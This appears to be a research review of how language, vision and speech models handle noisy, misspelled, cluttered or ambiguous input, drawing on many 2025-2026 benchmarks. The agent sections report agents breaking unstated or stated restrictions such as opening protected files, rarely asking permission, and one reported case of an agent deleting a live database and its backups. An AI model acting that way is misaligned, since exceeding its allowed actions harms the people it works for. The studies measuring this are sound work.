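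Removing noise from the audio first often lowered accuracy. De Oliveira and colleagues tried five noise-removal programs, and all five lowered accuracy for both people and Parakeet but raised it for QuartzNet. The researchers suggest that the better recognisers' training included plenty of noise but few of the distortions that noise-removal software leaves behind.

### Training on damaged data

The speech results suggest that training on noisy recordings helps. Parakeet and Whisper were trained on very large collections that included such recordings, and even Whisper Base beat the larger wav2vec2 by almost 16 points in noise. But Parakeet and Whisper also have a built-in way to predict which words tend to follow each other, so they can guess a word that noise obscures. The comparison can't separate the effect of this ability from that of the training data.

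Li and colleagues gave a small version of Qwen2.5-VL extra training on spatial reasoning tasks with images of mixed sizes, and its average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.8%. The largest gain, 15 points, was on the kind of question it had been trained on. Its accuracy still varied almost as much across image sizes as before, so the improvement may come more from training on the tasks than from training on small images.

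Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* by training matched pairs of models. For one model in each pair, they damaged parts of its internal representation of each training picture and trained it to recover the original. With LLaVA, an older open model, severe image noise lowered accuracy on questions about everyday scenes by 4.5 points after ordinary training (from 61.9% to 57.4%) and by 3.1 points after the special training (from 63.5% to 60.4%).

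The method helped much less when a model had to read words in photographs. Severe noise cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 81.8% to 34.1% after ordinary training, a drop of 47.7 points, and from 83.7% to 36.5% after the special training, a drop of 47.2 points.

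## How much do misspelled and cluttered texts lower language models' accuracy?

Light misspelling usually lowers language models' accuracy by a point or two. Heavy misspelling, or irrelevant text that resembles the answer, can lower it by tens of points. Researchers disagree about how robust the models are largely because they test different amounts and kinds of error.

### Missing accents and wrong keys

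*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of everyday French, offers some of the best-controlled evidence. The researchers took questions from seven kinds of task, including reading comprehension, mathematics and rating customer reviews. They altered each question in one of three ways: dropping apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), dropping accents ("ecole" for "école"), or replacing letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. Each alteration had a mild and a strong version. The mild version had missing accents or wrong letters in about 5% of words, and the strong version added more to reach 10%. For apostrophes, the figures were 2.5% and 5%. The researchers left numbers unchanged, and human reviewers checked a sample to make sure the correct answers were still correct.

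Six open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered 3,360 questions in all three versions.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, mild | Accuracy, strong | Brier score, original | Brier score, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 73.2% | 72.2% | 0.370 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 78.0% | 77.1% | 0.314 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 0.276 | 0.289 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 61.7% | 61.1% | 0.597 | 0.608 |
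| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 0.394 | 0.407 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 78.1% | 78.0% | 0.368 | 0.379 |

Accuracy fell slightly at each step in every model. The strong changes lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points, and larger models lost less than smaller ones in the same family. Only the losses of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were statistically significant.

Typing errors did the most harm at the strong setting, where they lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 0.9 points and Qwen3-8B's by 4.0. Most of the new mistakes were on questions where the model had barely preferred the right answer. Even very small changes could matter. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 300 when asked to divide 30,000 by 10 twice in a question with some accents missing, but it answered wrongly when one more accent was removed.

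### Right answers, wrong confidence

Accuracy ignores how sure a model is of its answers. The Brier score takes this into account. For one question it is

Brier score = sum over all options of (probability given to the option − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Averaged over many questions, the score runs from 0 (always certain and right) to 2 (always certain and wrong). Suppose a model answers ten questions with two options each, and gets eight right whether or not they contain misspellings:

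- Correct spelling, 80% sure of every answer: 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32
- Misspelled, 99% sure of every answer: 0.8 × 0.0002 + 0.2 × 1.96 = 0.39

Its accuracy is still 80%, but its Brier score is worse because it is now almost certain of its two wrong answers.

In the French benchmark, the Brier score worsened for all six models, and larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen3-32B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B, but its Brier score rose more, by 0.013 compared with 0.009.

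A rising Brier score can reflect more wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed. For Gemma-3-27B, it was 16.4 points on the original questions and 16.6 on the strong versions, so the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy even before the text was altered. Yu and colleagues found a larger change in one band of answers from Qwen3-14B. When that model was about 46% sure, it was right 51% of the time on the original questions and 34% of the time on the strong versions.

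Misplaced confidence was easier to fix than lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number fitted to correctly spelled questions. This cut Gemma-3-27B's gap between confidence and accuracy on the strong versions from 16.6 points to 3.1. Running the text through a spelling and grammar checker before testing recovered 0.2 to 0.9 points of accuracy.

### Robust to what?

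Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that language models "are robust to linguistic errors", but they make the remark in passing, in a paper about faulty Icelandic benchmarks, and give no measurements. They mean the natural slips someone might make when typing a question into a chatbot, which often leave its meaning clear. They worry more about test items that are wrong. In one reading test, the correct answer was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic version gave the word for the bird.

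The mild French setting is probably close to the errors they mean, and its results support their view. Accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points in every model, and none of those losses was statistically significant.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites a 2023 study that reported losses of roughly 20% to 33% from typos and other small changes, and expects AI systems to do worse for people without lawyers partly for this reason. But the older research is a poor guide to ordinary typing, since much of it used artificial errors or errors designed to make models fail.

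Studies also define "robust" differently. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and the older BlueBERT on health-related texts. Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 comparisons, but they counted any loss below 5% as stable. By that standard, every model in the French benchmark was stable overall, although Yu and colleagues describe their results as a consistent decline.

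Joshi and colleagues also replaced words with others that sound alike, such as "heel" for "heal", to imitate mistakes in dictation. These did about as little harm as typing errors, while deleting words did more. Some of the improvements were accidents of how the answers were scored. One model had classified a summary about gallbladder cancer under tumours, but the answer key listed it under digestive disease. When words like "cancer" were misspelled, the model switched to digestive disease and was marked correct.

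Many real messages contain no typos. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typo. If a typo lowered accuracy by four points in those searches, average accuracy across all searches would fall by only about 0.6 points. That average would not show the larger loss for people who make many mistakes.

### Realistic errors and extreme ones

Random typing errors can lower accuracy much more than the ones people make. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates human typing errors on keyboards for 12 languages. Participants judged about 10 of the program's 15 English sentences natural, compared with 5 of 15 for one that ignored the keyboard layout. The table shows Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on mathematics problems in four languages with three sources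 of error.

| Error rate | Imitated slips | Errors from Wikipedia's edit history | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 46.9% |
| 40% | 42.7% | 36.2% | 26.0% |
| 70% | 38.8% | 16.4% | 12.0% |

Only the first row resembles ordinary typing. At that error rate, simulated typing errors lowered average scores across several tasks and languages by 3.7% to 9.9%, depending on model size. Gemma models did slightly better on English text with errors than without, while Qwen models' scores fell by 17.5% in Bengali.

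In Japanese, one wrong key can do more damage, because software converts typed Roman letters into Japanese characters. For example, swapping the last two letters of *sanka* ("participation") produces a meaningless string. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) found that swapped and wrong keys lowered accuracy across 11 models. Choosing the wrong word with the same sound (*sanka* can also mean "oxidation") had little effect.

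*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses from errors in 10% of words. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, swapping neighbouring letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 56.9%. Adding "um" and "you know" lowered it by only half a percentage point.

Models process text in chunks called tokens. The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to typos breaking familiar words into unusual tokens, which then draw too much of the model's attention. Redirecting that attention alone doesn't help. When the researchers gave models the attention pattern from the correctly spelled question but left the typos in place, accuracy clearly fell further in three of four models. Restoring both the words and the attention pattern recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three of the four.

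The size of these losses is less certain. When 10% of words contained a wrong-key typo, Llama-3.1-8B lost 18 points on GSM8K in the main test, 5 in a second experiment and 38 in a third. The samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 questions, but sampling error can't explain differences that large.

Some of the errors may also have removed information. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the GSM8K failures to numbers, and a reader can't work out the correct price from a wrong digit. Yu and colleagues kept errors out of the numbers in their French mathematics questions, and strong typing errors didn't lower Qwen3-14B's accuracy and lowered Qwen3-8B's by about 3 points. The comparison is rough because the French questions were multiple choice and the models didn't write out their reasoning.

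### Messages from patients

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered medical texts without changing the clinical facts. They tested four models that are now old: GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med. In simulated consultations, typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7%.

The typos may not have caused all of that drop. Changing the text to all capitals, changing it to all lower case and swapping the patient's gender each lowered accuracy by a similar amount. There is no obvious reason why such different changes would do similar harm, so something common to all the altered runs may have contributed.

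The researchers also rewrote patients' written questions in uncertain or dramatic language and checked whether the models advised people to manage the problem at home. Models' answers vary even when the question is identical, so the researchers subtracted that normal variation. Uncertain wording still changed the advice in 9.8% of cases, dramatic wording in 12.9% and typos in 7.0%. Overall accuracy on these written questions didn't change, but dramatic wording led to a 5.9 percentage point rise in the rate at which models wrongly told people to look after themselves, which is a dangerous error.

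A Llama-3 model did the rewriting and classified the advice, so its mistakes could explain some of these shifts. Doctors may be less affected. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports follow-up work, then under review, in which changes of style and tone didn't affect clinicians' judgement.

### Irrelevant sentences and buried facts

Filler words do little harm, but irrelevant facts can cause calculation errors. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant details to a school mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. *DAGGER* (2026), which also uses problems in Bangla, reports that irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of the small Qwen 2.5 3B from 53.7% to 13.0%. The most harmful additions were quantities belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the problem. Models trained to reason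 at length did much better, but needed more computation.

Finding one planted sentence in a long document is easier. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) cites near-perfect results for Gemini 1.5 in 2024, when it could take in a million tokens. But such tests rarely include material that competes with the answer. Lee and colleagues added a random document, an unrelated chat or a misleading passage to questions from 11 existing tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, and MultihopRAG, where a model must combine facts from several documents.

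| Added text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | Gemini 2.5 Pro, MultihopRAG | gpt-oss-120b, MultihopRAG | DeepSeek-R1, MultihopRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 84.0 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| Random document | 81.3 | 81.0 | 74.0 | 41.0 |
| Unrelated chat | 83.3 | 82.8 | 71.3 | 65.3 |
| Misleading passage | 83.2 | 33.0 | 72.4 | 63.3 |

The models were vulnerable to different kinds of added text. A misleading passage lowered Gemini's accuracy on MultihopRAG by 51 points and gpt-oss's by less than 5, while a random document hurt DeepSeek far more than it hurt the other two. The misleading passages differ from clutter because a language model wrote them to resemble the question, and a convincing one might fool a person too.

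Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, overstates the typical loss. It comes from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and uses the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down, and that model scored 0.8% on one of the 11 tests. The ordinary average of its scores fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a loss of about 45%.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models do not reliably lose less accuracy to typing errors. Zhu and colleagues gave two generations of OpenAI models the same four tests, with wrong-key typos in 10% of the words. GPT-4o fell from 87.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5.4 from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5.4 fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Each score seems to be based on only about 400 questions, so the extra loss with reasoning on needs confirmation. When letters were swapped instead, GPT-5.4 lost 5 points and GPT-4o lost 6.

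Which company made a model may matter as much as how old the model is. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only about 2%. They also tried other changes to words, such as splitting them or running them together. The most harmful change on each of six tests lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 9.4 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. These are worst cases, so a typical change would do less harm.

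Small open models show signs of progress. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 of them on identifying what a user wants. Qwen2-7B had the highest score on clean text, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. Such a ratio can be large simply because the smaller loss is close to zero. Putting all the text in lower case made no measurable difference to the models with reasonable scores on clean text.

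None of these typing tests included the leading models of late 2026.

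## What do AI agents do when instructions are ambiguous or incomplete?

AI agents usually guess, even when they could ask. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents asked for missing information in 5% to 32% of runs, depending on what was missing.

A misspelled question usually still contains everything needed to answer it. An incomplete instruction doesn't, and this puts a ceiling on how well any system can do. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to "send Sam the report", and the office has two Sams who are equally likely to be the one she means. An assistant that can't ask and finds no clue elsewhere will be right half the time over many such requests, however intelligent it is. In general:

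highest possible average = average probability of the most likely reading

With three equally likely Sams, the ceiling is 33%. If one Sam receives nine in ten of the manager's reports, it is 90%. (Sending the report to everyone called Sam would always reach the right one, but also the wrong ones.)

Testers therefore need to know whether a system notices the gap and what it does next. It can ask, look for the answer in the manager's old emails, or avoid actions that would be hard to undo. It can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that do research for users, counts this separately from asking and from not noticing the gap.

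### One task, seven versions

Huang and colleagues adapted 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting permissions on a folder, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has a complete version and six others, in which one of three things is either ambiguous or missing:

- The goal. One complete request asks for the number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for a "suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal just says where the file is.
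- The context. A request for a sales report no longer says which data source is the authoritative one.
- The constraints. A request to schedule a meeting no longer bans the agent from opening protected files.

Five models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, and GLM-5.3) each ran in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. Three runs of every combination made 20,160 runs in total.

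A run succeeds only if it is both complete and compliant. It is complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps, and compliant if the agent broke none of the task's restrictions.

| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
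| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 points and unclear context cut it by 51.3. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0. A tester who scored only completion would have seen almost no problem, because the agents finished the work while doing things that were off limits. When no constraints were stated, the agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded.

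Agents used the most tokens when the context was unclear, averaging about 174,000 per run, compared with 107,000 when the instructions were complete. This may be because they spent longer comparing sources.

### Was the test fair?

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked what to produce and then waited counted as failing to complete the task, although waiting may have been the best thing it could do. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at 141 runs in which GLM-5.3 had no goal and worked in the Codex harness. In 112 of them, it broke no rules but didn't complete the task. It had asked for information in 55 of those 112 runs, so about half of these apparent failures may have been sensible.

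The researchers also estimated how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced the result of that run with the agent's average on the complete version of the task. When goals were missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%, still less than half the rate with complete instructions, because in most runs the agents never asked. The estimate is generous, since it assumes perfect answers and ignores any rules an agent broke before asking.

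A bigger problem with the constraint results is that the scoring held agents to restrictions nobody had told them about. In the meeting task, the complete request bans protected files, and one tool's description warns that it exposes credentials. The version with missing constraints drops both and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that followed this advice broke a hidden rule. A conscientious human assistant might well have done the same, so the 0% success rate is weak evidence about the agents' judgement.

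The ambiguous version is better evidence. It still tells the agent not to retrieve clearly secret material, but it describes the protected files as relevant to the final submission. The agent could finish the task without opening them, so a cautious agent didn't face the 50% ceiling here. Even so, compliance across the 48 tasks fell to 46.6%, and agents rarely asked for permission.

### The best system depends on the instructions

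The next table shows each model's success rate, averaged over the four harnesses. "Unclear" is the average of the six ambiguous and incomplete versions, and the last column uses Huang and colleagues' estimate of how much answers would have helped.

| Model | Success, complete | Success, unclear | Asked, unclear | Success, unclear, if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 13.2% | 26.5% |
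| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 6.8% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 15.9% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 15.0% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored within two points of each other when instructions were complete. When instructions were unclear, Flash succeeded almost twice as often as Luna, and the two GPT models fell from first and second place to fourth and fifth. The order on unclear tasks stays the same when models get credit for asking questions, so the lack of replies to those questions doesn't explain the change.

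Crediting agents for asking questions changes how the harnesses compare. Agents in Codex succeeded slightly more often on unclear tasks than agents in NullClaw (22.2% against 19.9%). But agents in NullClaw asked questions in 26.6% of runs, at least twice as often as in any other harness. If the agents' questions had been answered, NullClaw would have led Codex by 6.4 points.

The best harness also depends on the model. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, yet GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest success rate on unclear tasks of all 20 combinations, at 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the same harness was 6.9%. With only 48 tasks, small differences between averages are unreliable. Codex beat OpenClaw by 1.5 points overall, but did better on 24 tasks and worse on 19.

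### Acting without knowing the task

One reason agents don't ask for clarification may be that the situation suggests an obvious next step. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from the middle of recorded tasks, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and told models they could act or ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 94.6% in a simulated web shop and 36.7% in simulated science experiments.

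In the household setting, it acted 99.7% of the time when there was an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, and 28.9% of the time when it had a real choice to make. Some models carried on even after their responses acknowledged that the task was missing. The models could still see their earlier actions and may have inferred a goal from them, which is reasonable when choosing which cupboard to open but a poor way to choose what to buy.

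Wrong guesses do more damage on live computer systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported case from 2026 in which an agent meant to work on a test system deleted a company's live database and its backups. The researchers gave coding agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a codebase, each worded in 32 ways. Depending on the model and harness, the agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

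Agents changed the wrong thing mainly because of vague references such as "the old one". They were barely less likely to act when the wording showed that a mistake would affect a shared live system. These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because only one of the 32 wordings was completely explicit and the researchers had turned off the usual confirmation requests.

### A test that guessing can't pass

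In *AmbiBench*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found an even steeper drop in phone agents. They wrote 240 tasks for 25 apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. The detailed instruction for a McDonald's order describes the steps screen by screen, including the choice of a medium Coke Zero with no ice. The ambiguous version is "Order a hamburger meal". One agent, AutoGLM, completed 65.2% of the tasks with detailed instructions and none of those with ambiguous ones.

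That result reflects the ceiling more than any weakness in AutoGLM, which couldn't ask questions in this test. Sun and colleagues also set the hidden preferences to differ from the app's default, so that an agent couldn't succeed by luck. For example, if the app adds an ordinary Coke unless told otherwise, the imaginary customer wants a Coke Zero. Real customers often want the default, so guessing would work better for them.

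Agents that could ask questions did somewhat better. The best version of one such agent, Fairy, completed 26.2% of tasks whose instructions named the main item but left out details. When the researchers repeated the tasks it had completed without letting it ask questions, it failed all of them. It might have failed a few on a second attempt anyway, but chance is unlikely to explain every failure. Even this version asked too little, and its questions recovered only 17.7% of the missing details on average.

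### Succeeding every time

An agent that guesses may be right on one run and wrong on the next. An average success rate hides this, so researchers also use pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. For a task on which it succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Imagine one agent that succeeds in one of three runs on every task, and another that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. Both have a success rate of 33%, but pass^3 is 0% for the erratic agent and 33% for the consistent one.

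On the unclear tasks in AM-Bench, agents in Codex succeeded at least once in three attempts more often than agents in NullClaw (36.1% against 28.1%), but succeeded all three times less often (9.7% against 12.1%). Someone who can check the results and try again might prefer Codex, while someone who needs the first attempt to work every time might prefer NullClaw.

Clearer instructions can make agents more consistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop software tasks, to state what counted as success. Each agent attempted every task three times.

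| Model | Success rate, original | Success rate, clearer | pass^3, original | pass^3, clearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Kimi's gain in pass^3 is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also based the new wording on the program that grades the tasks, so the agents learned what the program checks for, which may not be what a user would have meant.

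OSWorld wasn't designed to test ambiguity, but if clearer wording raises success by 2.9 to 10.5 points, some of the original tasks weren't fully specified, and unclear instructions already lower the ordinary score.

Feedback on failed attempts helped more than clearer wording. A simulated user told the agents what they had got wrong and let them retry up to five times, which raised Kimi's pass^3 to 63.4%. When Kimi was told only that it had failed, its pass^3 was 49.6%.

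### What answers are worth

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, directly measured how much answers help agents. They deleted one or two details from tasks that require various software tools, then ran the agents with and without a simulated user who could supply those details. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Complete | One detail missing | One missing, could ask | Two missing | Two missing, could ask |
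|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

The choice of tasks exaggerates the initial drop in scores. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that the three models with perfect scores had already solved, and half of the altered versions were ones that agents had failed in every trial without the missing detail. The gains from asking questions are more informative. Asking raised scores by up to 41.9 points, but no model fully regained its score on complete tasks. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models asked too few.

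Training can teach a model to get similar results with fewer questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to question users about incomplete software bug reports before a separate coding agent started work. The agent fixed 41.6% of the bugs when it had complete reports and 22.4% when it had incomplete reports and no questions were asked. With the small model's questions, it fixed 36.8%, closing three-quarters of that gap. It fixed about as many with GPT-5's questions (35.6%), but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report, compared with 3.0 for the trained model.

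Much of the improvement came from asking things that users could answer. A person reporting a bug can paste in an error message, but probably doesn't know the internal state of the program. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained the agent without the reward for answerable questions, it fixed 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. Simulated users gave the answers in these experiments, and real users may be less patient or less accurate.

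### When a question isn't worth asking

A question can reveal something about the user and still be useless. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers can't affect the choice, but asking when they need to arrive can. The value of a question is therefore

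expected result after asking − expected result without asking

If a manager's instruction mentions Sam and could equally likely mean either of two people, an answer to the question "Which Sam?" raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points. If one Sam is the right one 90% of the time, the gain is only 10 points, and the manager may prefer an occasional mistake to constant interruptions.

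CLEAT is a training method based on this difference. It runs the agent from the same point in a conversation with and without a particular question, and rewards questions that lead to a better result. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it had the highest average score in all ten tests. It was 6.5 points more accurate than the next-best method at judging whether a request lacked information.

Agents can often ask far fewer questions with little loss in performance. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), limiting customer-service agents to between one and three questions cut the estimated burden on users' attention by 36% to 73%. The agents still earned 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that allowing a moderate number of questions raised average success on airline and retail tasks from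 about 15% to over 21%, but that asking too many was counterproductive.

People may also stop paying attention to what they are approving. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but a person who has already approved dozens is less likely to notice one that should be refused.

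Clarifying questions, even useful ones, can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose AI assistant had asked such questions spent less time checking its response and were more willing to use it unchanged. When the response broke one of their requirements, they were more likely to leave the mistake in if the assistant had asked about that requirement.

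## Does a low-signal test tell us anything the clean score does not?

Low-signal tests can separate AI systems that tie on clean ones. No published study seems to have measured whether they also improve predictions of how well a system works in actual use. Existing studies mostly address the easier question of how well a system's clean score predicts its low-signal score.

### Expected losses and surprising ones

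Researchers usually start by giving every model the same items in clean and degraded form. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with 849 multiple-choice questions about pictures. Each picture has a clean version and 95 damaged ones, covering 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. The questions stay the same, so a lower score on the damaged pictures can't be due to harder questions.

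The next step is to plot each model's degraded score against its clean score and fit a line through the points. The line gives the degraded score we would expect from a model with a given clean score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, called the remainder effective robustness:

effective robustness = actual degraded accuracy − degraded accuracy expected from the clean score

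In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher degraded score, but it also started higher. If the line predicts 70% for a clean score of 80% and 80% for a clean score of 90%, the first model's effective robustness is +5 points and the second's is −4. Effective robustness therefore measures dissociation without requiring two models with identical clean scores.

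For the five speech recognisers in the noise test described earlier, a straight line fitted to their scores accounts for 87% of the variation in noisy accuracy, so the clean score is a good guide overall. Whisper Base and Parakeet both had a clean score of 97.0%, for which the line predicts 85.7% in noise. Whisper Base scored almost exactly that, but Parakeet scored about 9 points higher. Five recognisers are too few for a dependable line, but their results show that clean scores can track noisy scores closely overall and still leave a large difference between two systems unexplained.

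### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence for a sceptic about low-signal testing. They trained more than 3,000 image-recognition models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. Before fitting each line relating scores on one test to scores on another, they converted the accuracies into standard deviations with the function z from the formula for d′. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for.

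| Original test | New test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | Newly collected photographs | 0.996 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | The same, with fog added | 0.990 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | The same, with brightness changed | 0.940 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | The same, with random noise added | 0.44 |
| Satellite images | Later images, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
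| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

The fog result is a particular problem for the eye-chart comparison. Fog lowers contrast, which is what a contrast chart is meant to test for, yet a model's accuracy on clear pictures almost completely predicted its accuracy in fog. The models still lost accuracy in fog, but a separate fog test would barely have changed their ranking.

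Miller and colleagues show how this could happen with a simplified problem in which a model sorts items into two categories. If a change in the data multiplies the distance between the categories by α and the random spread within them by γ, then for simple classifiers:

z(accuracy on new data) ≈ (α/γ) × z(accuracy on original data)

If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a model with 95% accuracy should fall to about 88%, and one with 80% should fall to about 72%. Every model loses accuracy, and its original score determines how much.

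The relationship between accuracy on clean and altered images weakens when the change affects some kinds of variation in the data more than others. Random noise does this because it varies independently from pixel to pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same statistical structure as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This suggests that we can learn more from a noise test than from a fog test, at least for models like these.

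The most extreme exception was a test of tumour detection in tissue samples from a hospital that hadn't supplied any training images. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's samples. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation. But hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and photograph tissue, so this is evidence about unfamiliar images more than faint ones.

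The models in the 2021 study probably fit the lines more closely than today's leading models would if a buyer compared them. The study's models ranged from very weak to very strong, which raises R² just as a wide range of eyesight raises the correlation between vision tests. Most were also trained on the same images. When Miller and colleagues tried models pretrained on other data, some stayed on the line and others didn't. Modern commercial models are trained on different datasets, so we have less reason to expect a single line to fit them all.

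### Do newer models stay on the line?

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 language models on six benchmarks, using five rewordings of each question. Scores fell significantly on the reworded questions, but the models' rankings stayed fairly stable.

This supports the sceptic, but the wide range of scores again weakens the evidence. The models' average scores on the original questions ran from 24% to 87%, and six models did no better than guessing. Rewording is unlikely to lift one of those six above a model that scores 80%. The top five were only about a point apart, and a stable ranking across the whole list is weak evidence that their order would hold. Rewording also leaves all the information in place, so it is a milder test than fog or missing details.

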